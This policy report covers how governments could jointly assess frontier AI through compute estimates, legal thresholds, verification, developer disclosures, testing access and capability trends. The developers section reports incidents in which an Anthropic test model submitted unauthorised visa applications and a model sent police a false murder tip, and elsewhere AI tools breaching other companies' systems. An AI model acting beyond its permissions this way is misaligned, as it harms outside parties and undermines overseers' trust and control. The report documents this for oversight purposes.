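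The evidence is usually better for American sites than for Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has 946 megawatts of power for computing and the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100 chips. The analysts could compare the company's stock-market filing, which listed chips and power, with the cooling equipment, which could support about 850 megawatts, and the power equipment, which could support about 900.

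There was less evidence for Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* infers that buildings had opened from coloured smears on the images of cooling fans, which suggest that the fans were turning, and in one case from cars parked outside. It dates another building partly from a local government notice. It estimates the site's power at 170 megawatts and its computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents.

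Horinger therefore has about 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but 7% of its computing capacity. On these estimates, the American site gets roughly two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt, so a government that compared only electricity would greatly overestimate Horinger's capacity. Horinger may not be China's largest site. In June, Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Alibaba's Zhangbei data centre at about 130,000 H100-equivalents.

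National totals are less certain than figures for single sites. Drawing mainly on customs records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. An older count of known chip clusters, from May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. Both show a large American lead, but they measure different things, so the lower figure for China is not evidence that its share shrank. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

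Epoch AI's database of data centres covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, though the true figure could be between 30% and 79%. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, where companies file public permits and financial disclosures. Chinese officials can therefore learn more from public sources about American compute than American officials can about Chinese compute. As a result, the United States would gain more than China from an exchange of figures, which gives China less reason to agree to one.

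Other governments would also have to trust the method. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. It also notes that another tracker, SemiAnalysis, sells its model to companies and does not publish it. If several states wanted to accept one set of estimates, their analysts would probably need to read the same images separately and compare results, much as the safety institutes did with test scores.

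### How much warning construction gives

The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI (2025) was mapping several sites that would each soon need a gigawatt of power. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that construction took from just over a year to about 3.6 years across the sites in Epoch AI's data.

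Some builders are much faster. Land clearing for Colossus 2 began in February 2025, beside an existing building. The first chips were running by October, and the site reached its present capacity in June 2026, less than 16 months after work began. At Horinger, about 20 months passed between the opening ceremony and the first working building. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) cites four months as the fastest buildout of any frontier data centre so far, and therefore recommends that a state leaving a treaty on training limits give four months' notice, so that the others have time to respond if an outsider starts to build.

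These dates are approximate. Free satellite images arrive about every three days, but their resolution is low and clouds can obscure the site. Sharper images are sporadic. Without evidence to the contrary, Epoch AI assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. The dates are precise enough for a government to learn that a rival will have a much larger site next year, but not whether a particular training run has begun.

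An assessment of compute also goes out of date quickly. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, a year-old figure for the largest site will be less than a third of the current one.

### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers use training compute because they can apply it early. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the reasoning: larger training runs have produced more capable models, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or they fail. A law based directly on capabilities would be better targeted, as Belfield acknowledges, but it would take effect later.

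The European Union has the lowest of the main thresholds. Under its AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The 100,000-chip run in the example would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on its third day, but its developer would have known this from the plan. The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, to help determine which models count as general-purpose.

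California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. South Korea's AI law leaves the threshold to a government decree, which also sets it at 10²⁶. The same figure appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, regardless of how much compute went into the model. Belfield mentions a draft Chinese AI law that would have tied extra scrutiny to compute, but the draft is not binding, so no one has to report under it.

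A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would thus come under the EU's rules for systemic risk but not under California's rules for frontier models. A developer could still report the same number to both authorities, so different thresholds are less of a problem for a shared assessment than different ways of counting would be. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the European total includes compute used to generate synthetic training data. California's definition expressly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention synthetic data, so a developer could report two different totals for one model without breaking either law.

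A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes far less compute, so a company can generally do it without taking on those duties.

The thresholds are also becoming less selective as data centres grow. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁵ operations in about three hours and 10²⁶ in about 32 hours. Horinger would need about 18 days for 10²⁶. The EU can raise its threshold, and its lawmakers expected to adjust it over time. For a shared assessment, though, states would learn more from an estimate of each model's compute, with a margin of error, than from a list of models above a threshold.

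### Checking what a state declares

A rival may want stronger proof than the satellite images and company reports that may satisfy an ally. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how the United States and China could check each other's declarations if both had the political will to allow it. They assume that a state trying to cheat would have ample money and skill.

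Inspectors would start by locating the chips. Few factories make them, so inspectors could register chips at the factory and track them from there. Scher and Thiergart think this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites. Inspectors could also locate new chips by timing their replies to signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Delaying the reply could only make the chip seem further away.

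This method would be less intrusive than a visit because it would give a rival only a chip's rough location. But each chip would need a secret cryptographic key to prove its identity, and a state that extracted the key could have another computer respond in its place. Chips already in use would need an extra processor, and chips that smugglers had diverted before registration would not appear. The location also would not show how the chip was being used.

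Inspectors could also visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This requires no new technology, so states could begin immediately. Inspections would establish how many chips a declared site has, which satellite analysts can only estimate, but they would not find undeclared sites. Governments may also be reluctant to let a rival's inspectors into buildings that hold their companies' valuable secrets.

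Checking what a site is used for is the hardest part. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and inspectors check samples of it. Inspectors can do this, for instance, by rerunning part of a declared job in a facility that both sides trust. The aim is to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

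The site in the 100,000-chip example has 240 million chip-hours over 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 69 million of them, or 29%, so inspectors must account for more than 71% of the site's chip-hours to rule out a hidden run of that size. If the state could spread the run across ten such sites, it would need only 3% of the chip-hours at each, and inspectors would have to account for more than 97% at every site.

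States could avoid some of this accounting by limiting the connections between chips. In one version, chips are placed in groups of 128, with fast links within each group and very slow links to the outside. These chips can still answer users' questions, which involves sending small amounts of text, but they can't efficiently take part in a large training run, which requires exchanging huge updates to the weights. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing any code. But some newer training methods spend much of their compute generating text, which these chips could still do.

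Other methods would give inspectors more detail but are less mature. Power consumption might help distinguish training from ordinary use, though Scher and Thiergart doubt it would work against a state trying to disguise its activity. A tamper-proof processor beside each chip could compare the chip's memory with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be designed and tested in under two years, but most of the mechanisms they survey need years of research first. In the meantime, they expect interviews and whistleblower protection to be effective, since an employee may know about a secret project that no instrument would detect.

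A shared assessment needs much less evidence than a limit on training, which states can enforce only if they show that no hidden run exists anywhere. To agree on roughly who could train the next frontier model, states mainly need credible totals of the computing power at the largest sites, and an error of 30% would seldom change the answer. Chip registers and occasional visits might be enough, and would reveal much less about what companies are working on.

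### Why compute predicts capability imperfectly

Even a perfect count of chips would leave a lot of uncertainty about the models. Better algorithms and data let developers get more from the same compute, so Finke expects AI to keep improving even under a treaty that capped training runs below their usual size. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, performed comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, because its developers carefully selected and cleaned its training data. Those results don't show that the two models are equally capable overall, but an official who ranked them by size would have expected a much wider gap.

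Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to estimate. In this stage the model attempts many tasks, and the developer's software adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the compute goes into generating attempts, and outsiders rarely know how many the model made. The formula based on parameters and training tokens misses this compute if the analyst counts only the original training text. The hardware method can include it only if the analyst knows how long the chips spent on it.

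Training compute also excludes the computing power used to run a model. Using more of it raised Mythos's performance in the British tests. Chip counts may also understate a country's capacity to run models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because running a model depends heavily on memory and the links between chips.

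A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's outputs, and so gain some of its abilities without paying for the compute that produced them. Chips with equal computing capacity on paper may also not be equally useful in practice. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

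Smuggling adds uncertainty about who has those chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, a range wider than the capacity of Colossus 2. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese compute. Some of the evidence comes from journalists' interviews, sales contracts and photographs, and may include the same chips more than once. Trade records are a separate clue, because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

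Finally, the owner of a chip is often not its user. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. Anthropic shares Colossus 2 with SpaceXAI and another company. Much of the world's AI compute doesn't go to frontier developers. A developer can also rent chips in another country, and those chips will count towards that country's total. Epoch AI's June table named no user for DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, one of the five most powerful data centres it now tracks. Satellite images can't show who is using such a site, and the contracts that could are usually secret.

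## Developers: who they are, what they report and whom they let test

A government usually has to ask a company who is using a data centre and for which model. The answer matters because the danger from a model depends on who holds it. Suppose a model can finish the 32-step network attack in the British tests. Its developer can cut off a customer who uses it to attack a hospital, unless the developer has published the weights. A thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer may not notice the theft. If the developer uses the model only to write its own software, criminals can't misuse it, but the model could still make a serious mistake in systems that no outsider monitors.

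A list of models and test scores would have the same entry in all four cases. It also wouldn't show which governments can demand answers from the developer. The US government has many ways to press an American developer for information, while the German government has few unless the developer sells its model in Europe.

### A record for each developer

A shared assessment therefore needs a record for each developer as well as for each model. The record would state who owns the company, which country's laws govern it, and how much compute it owns and rents. It would also cover the company's unreleased models and their internal uses, how well the company protects its model weights, what its safety framework commits it to, and what has gone wrong. A safety framework is a developer's written plan for testing its models and for responding if they become dangerous.

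The public knows perhaps half of this about Anthropic. It is an American company that shares the Colossus 2 data centre with two other companies, and it publishes a safety framework. Outsiders know much less about its unreleased models, or about whether its security would withstand a foreign intelligence service. The research organisation RAND has a five-level scale for this kind of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. Other governments could judge the risk of proliferation much better if they knew a developer's level on this scale.

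The entry for incidents can be months out of date. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May, through a public web form. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them and that the model did not compromise the department's systems. Philadelphia police had separately received a false murder tip from an Anthropic model. Anthropic discovered the incidents only in late September, so a record compiled at the start of that month would have missed all of them. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will also report more incidents than one that doesn't, so a longer list doesn't necessarily mean a less reliable model.

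Internal deployment is the hardest entry to fill and may become the most important. A developer that uses an unreleased model to help build the next one could advance faster than its public releases suggest, leading other states to underestimate how far behind they are. In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

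### What the law requires

The European Union asks for the most. Under its AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document the model's design, training data and training compute, and the Commission's AI Office can ask to see the documents. If the model poses systemic risk, the company must also test it for serious dangers, protect its weights and report serious incidents. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and, normally before release, a report on each model. They have five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way.

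California's SB 53 places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe.

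New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers of the same size to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They must also register with the state and identify their main owners. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, which no other state law does, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Federal law may override these duties. In June the law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft federal bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

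Under China's 2023 rules, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Regulators can also ask about its training data. The rules exempt companies that do not offer their AI to the public in China, and therefore do not cover a model used only inside the company.

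| Rule | Entries it helps to fill | Who sees the answer | Can it pass to another state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Training compute, security of weights, safety framework, incidents | Mostly the AI Office; the public sees some summaries | Yes, to regulators in countries that have a confidentiality agreement with the EU |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, security of weights, risks of internal use, incidents | The public sees the framework; a state office receives the rest | The law lets the state send incident reports to the federal government, but does not mention foreign ones |
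| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Ownership, safety framework, incidents | The public sees the framework; state officials receive incident reports | Published parts can; the position for the rest is unclear |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Safety framework, incidents, audits from 2028 | The public sees the framework; state officials receive incident reports | Published parts can; the position for the rest is unclear |
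| China's 2023 rules | Identity of the provider, training data and algorithms | Chinese regulators; the public sees a list of registered services | Officials must keep commercial secrets confidential |

None of these rules requires developers to report all the compute they own and rent. The EU comes closest by requiring them to report the compute used to train each model. An official who wanted to know which company could train the next frontier model would still have to rely on satellite images, financial filings and guesswork.

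The rules also produce different records of the same event. Suppose that in February 2027 someone steals the weights of a model that an American company sells in Europe, and nobody is hurt. If the company has signed the European code, it should report the theft to the AI Office within five days. It would not have to tell California's emergency office. The British and Japanese governments would probably depend on the company or another government to tell them. The Commission could tell them if it had the right agreements, which makes the little-known European confidentiality clause useful to a shared assessment.

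### Reporting before a training run

Most of these reports reach governments when a model is about to be released or after something has gone wrong. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University argues that developers should tell governments sooner. The paper builds on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted in Seoul in 2024. The companies promised to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate" and to be open with the public about how they kept their commitments. They would share details with trusted parties, such as their home governments, where publication would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets.

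Belfield lists eight things a developer could disclose before a training run: the dates of the run, the expected compute, the training data, the expected capabilities, how the company will watch for surprises during training, which data centres it will use, how it will protect them, and who will test the resulting model and for how long. The company already has all this information, so Belfield expects the extra work to be small next to the cost of the run.

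Governments could also check some of the entries against each other. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips ran for 100 days. If a developer declared those chips and dates but a total of only 10²⁶ FLOP, the declaration would imply a utilisation of about 12%, far below the usual range. A government could then ask the developer to explain the low figure, which might have an innocent cause.

Belfield would decide separately for each piece of information who gets to see it. The names of outside testers could be public, since developers usually publish them after training anyway. A company could state publicly that its security meets its commitments, but tell only its government which RAND security level it has reached and what measures it has taken. It is harder to decide who should see training dates and compute, because competitors could use them to infer release dates and costs, while schools,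 job centres and safety institutes could use them to prepare. Belfield does not settle these cases and recommends weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

The case for giving testers advance notice is convincing, because an institute that knows when training will end can have staff and computing time ready. The case for disclosing expected capabilities is weaker, because even an honest forecast made before training could be badly wrong. Belfield accepts that training can produce surprises, and developers now get much of their models' improvement from post-training.

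The larger difficulty for a shared assessment is that developers would give confidential details to their home governments. If OpenAI reported to the US government and DeepSeek to the Chinese government, each government would learn more about its own companies and nothing new about the other's. Only information that companies publish or governments agree to share would bring the two governments' assessments closer together. Publishing even rough dates and compute totals might therefore do more for international agreement than a very thorough secret report.

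### The American testing framework

The US government has chosen a voluntary system that covers only cyber capabilities. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to develop classified tests of these capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". According to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify.

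Participating developers can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the government asks for up to 30 days of access before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Google and Microsoft had already agreed in May to give the government access to their models for national security purposes.

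The White House finalised the framework at the start of August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the framework document, its metrics or the date when companies would begin to use it. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

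*AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasts the classified American tests with the EU's public criteria. There are good reasons to keep the test questions and detailed results secret, but hiding the criteria also affects other governments. If the US government told British officials that a model was covered, they would learn that it had passed a threshold but not what the threshold was. If their own tests gave a different answer, they could not compare methods, as the American and Singaporean institutes did to resolve their disagreement over maths scores.

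The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Independent assessors would probably make the results more accurate, but the results would not be much more useful abroad unless the government also shared some of the evidence.

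It is also debatable how voluntary the system is. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but emphasises how much official machinery it creates. In July CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. But a White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A developer that expects the government to influence its customer list has a strong reason to volunteer for tests.

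The administration added further commitments on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary safety commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

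Ten days later, after Anthropic's disclosures, the White House task force on AI said that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair the harm. Its leaders said this was "not optional" but named no penalty or means of enforcement. The task force later urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Such protection might produce more reports than a demand without a penalty, because companies often stay silent mainly for fear of what regulators will do with the information.

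The rules may change again soon. The task force has 120 days from 15 October in which it must advise on how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and model control and accountability, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Biosecurity and model control and accountability go beyond the cyber tests in the June order.

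### The dispute over British access

The British institute had no legal right to test American models before release, but leading developers had let it do so since 2023. In September 2026 Anthropic left it out of the tests of Mythos 5.1, and on 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI launched several more models. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them.

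News reports attributed the restrictions on access to new models to the US government, although some headlines suggested that the companies were withdrawing their cooperation. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays that the Office of the National Cyber Director made the request and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) also attributes the restriction to the White House.

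American officials wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. One also told Politico that the US came first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The security argument has some force, because if a model can find software flaws faster than people can repair them, a government will want its own hospitals and power grids to have a head start. But Britain and the United States use much of the same software, so British testers might have helped to find the flaws that worried American officials. The two governments' institutes had tested Kimi K3 together only two months earlier.

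On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers can again give the British institute early access without conflict with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The reversal restored permission for the tests but gave Britain no right to them, so a similar request could stop them again. By then the British government was preparing to call for international regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

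### Relying on consent

Either the developer or the US government can end a foreign institute's access just when a model has new and worrying abilities, which is when other governments most need evidence. Bloomberg describes the British institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, yet a single request put its access in doubt. Smaller institutes have even less bargaining power.

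Consent also affects which models governments know about. If developers offer only some models for testing, those models may not be typical, and readers of the published results cannot tell what is missing. The American framework has the same weakness because developers can decline to take part. The framework is also secret, so other governments may not learn who has declined.

Compulsory testing also has limits. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for refusing. But a company can still avoid this testing by choosing not to sell the model in Europe.

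Willing developers may also provide better evidence than reluctant ones. They can switch off safeguards, explain how a model works best with tools and help fix broken tests. A company that acts only under a legal order could supply the model and little else. Voluntary testing of Mythos Preview produced the most detailed independent public account of its capabilities, and a legal demand might not have produced a better one.

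Governments could make voluntary access more dependable without turning it into a licensing requirement. Britain and the United States could agree how many days before release the British institute receives a model, and how long the US government may delay that access for security reasons. Developers could publish, for each model, which governments tested it, for how long and with which safeguards disabled, and which governments asked and were refused. Under these measures, Germany would still have had no access to Mythos, but its officials would have known which governments to ask for evidence.

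## Measuring how fast the frontier moves and who trails it

Even a government with full access to a developer's models gets evidence that soon goes out of date. The network of safety institutes ran its first pilot in the autumn of 2024 and finished its first best-practice document in July 2026. Over roughly the same period, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of models' general ability, rose by about 25 points. For comparison, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of June 2024, from OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025.

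Treaties usually move slowly. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving a treaty on training limits, which is shorter than the notice period in about 70% of a sample of 86 international agreements. Negotiators therefore need to know what models will probably be able to do when an agreement takes effect, and which countries will have such models by then. To predict this, they need comparable test results from several years, which are hard to get because the tests keep changing.

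### One scale for many benchmarks

The best models of 2023 and today are hard to compare on a single benchmark, because tests that were hard in 2023 are now too easy, and every 2023 model would have scored near zero on tests that are hard today. To compare them, the Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks through models that have taken more than one. Suppose model A scores 60% on an old test and model B scores 95%. On a newer test, B scores 20% and model C scores 70%. A and C have no test in common, but B's two results show roughly how much harder the newer test is, so an analyst can place all three models on one scale.

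The index does this for many models and benchmarks at once. It gives each model a single number for capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assumes that

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A program then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 160 is therefore as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above a model at 140, but it makes no sense to call it 7% better.

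Epoch AI measures the trend by fitting a straight line to the models that had the highest score when they came out. The line has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For non-reasoning models, including all earlier ones, the rate was 6 points a year. Epoch AI refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the data to estimate its uncertainty. The line fitted to models up to June 2026 predicted that the next record-setting model would score about 168 if it appeared in mid-November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174.

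Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, beating the previous record of 169. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record about a week later. A score of 174 is about five months ahead of the line. It is at the very top of the range, so it doesn't prove that progress has sped up, though a second company reaching the same level makes a fluke less likely.

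Part of the jump could also come from the index itself, because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results arrive. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4 in its spring analysis of open-weight models and at 161.7 in September, a revision that equals two months of progress. Two governments using different editions of the index can therefore disagree about the same model without either making a mistake.

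### Measuring difficulty in human hours

An index score does not show what a model can do for anyone. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure that is easier to interpret, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They developed it at METR, a non-profit evaluator that has since updated the estimates.

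METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the evaluators fit an S-shaped curve to the results, which in simplified form is

chance of success = σ(slope × (log of horizon − log of task length)).

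When the task is as long as the horizon, the chance is 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The model's chance of success can also be far from even on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so its two-hour tasks resemble two hours of a new hire's work more than two hours of work by someone who knows the project.

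METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It reports that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour.

Suppose two governments begin talks with a model in mind that has a 27-hour time horizon, and sign an agreement a year later. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles about 3.3 times in that year and grows about tenfold, to roughly 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. If it doubles every seven months, which was METR's original estimate of the long-run rate, it grows about 3.3-fold, to 89 hours, or just over two working weeks. After two years the two forecasts differ by a factor of more than nine. A mistake about the rate would therefore do much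 less damage to an agreement that the parties review every year than to one they intend to leave unchanged for five years.

### How far behind China and open models are

Every model at the frontier since 2023, as measured by the index, has come from the United States. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

At the American rate of progress of 14 points a year, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 8 points. If that rate doubled to 28 points a year and Chinese models stayed 8 points behind, the lag would fall to three and a half months, although the difference in ability had not changed. If Chinese models instead stayed seven months behind, the gap would grow to 16 points. "China is seven months behind" can therefore mean a gap of 8 points or 16, depending on the rate of progress, so a shared assessment should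 give the gap in both months and points.

Anyone can estimate a model's lag by finding the first American model that scored at least as high. The table does this for four open-weight Chinese models, using the scores Epoch AI published in September.

| Chinese model | Released in 2026 | Score (90% range) | First American model at that level | Lag in months | Points behind the best model on release |
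|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 (149.4–152.6) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.1 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | 149.2 (147.5–151.2) | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.0 (150.2–154.0) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 | 10.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

The result for DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to CAISI's estimate of eight months, which is reassuring because CAISI used its own set of benchmarks. But Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, was only five months behind. Two careful analysts could have given a minister different figures in the same week. The models' scores differed by less than two points, and their ranges overlap. The lags differed so much because the frontier rises in steps, and the two scores fell on either side of one.

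The estimated lag also depends on the margin of error in a single score. It would be about seven months if Kimi K3's true score were at the bottom of its range, and under three months if it were at the top. Any error in the American scores would add to this uncertainty. A government should therefore be slow to conclude from one release that China is catching up.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimated an average lag of four months and 8 points since January for open-weight models from any country. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had found three months and 7 points. On the trend line, however, 8 points would be about seven months of progress. Much of the mismatch is probably because the frontier advances in steps. Kimi K2.6 was 7.5 points behind the best model on its release day and 10.7 points behind three days later, when OpenAI released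 GPT-5.5 Pro, but its lag in months barely changed.

The estimates from May also predate Kimi K3, which was closer to the frontier than earlier open models, measured in either months or points. Moonshot published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), by 3 December the successor led the open-weight models on a rival index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The lead among open models can change within weeks, so an average over several months is a better basis for planning than the latest release. For a government repairing its software, the lag is roughly the time it has before anyone can download a model similar to those at the frontier.

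### AI that does AI research

A lag in months is useful for planning only if the rate of progress stays roughly constant. The most likely cause of a lasting change in that rate is AI doing more of the work of developing AI. This is the most important trend to watch for early warning, because it could show that the index is about to rise faster before any released model does. It also affects which countries can keep up. A developer whose models speed up its research could pull away from its rivals even if they all had the same number of chips.

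OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives the most useful figures from inside a company. It estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

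These percentages depend on which tasks researchers choose to give the agents. The figures will understate progress if researchers assign harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents usually fail. The company could remove most of this doubt by rerunning a fixed sample of tasks every few months.

A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of about that length or a little less, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) bases a broader critique on this kind of gap. It compares the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google report for internal work with METR-style horizons for the same models, and finds the METR-style ones 33 and 41 times longer. But Naam inferred those horizons from index scores, so the exact multiples deserve little weight.

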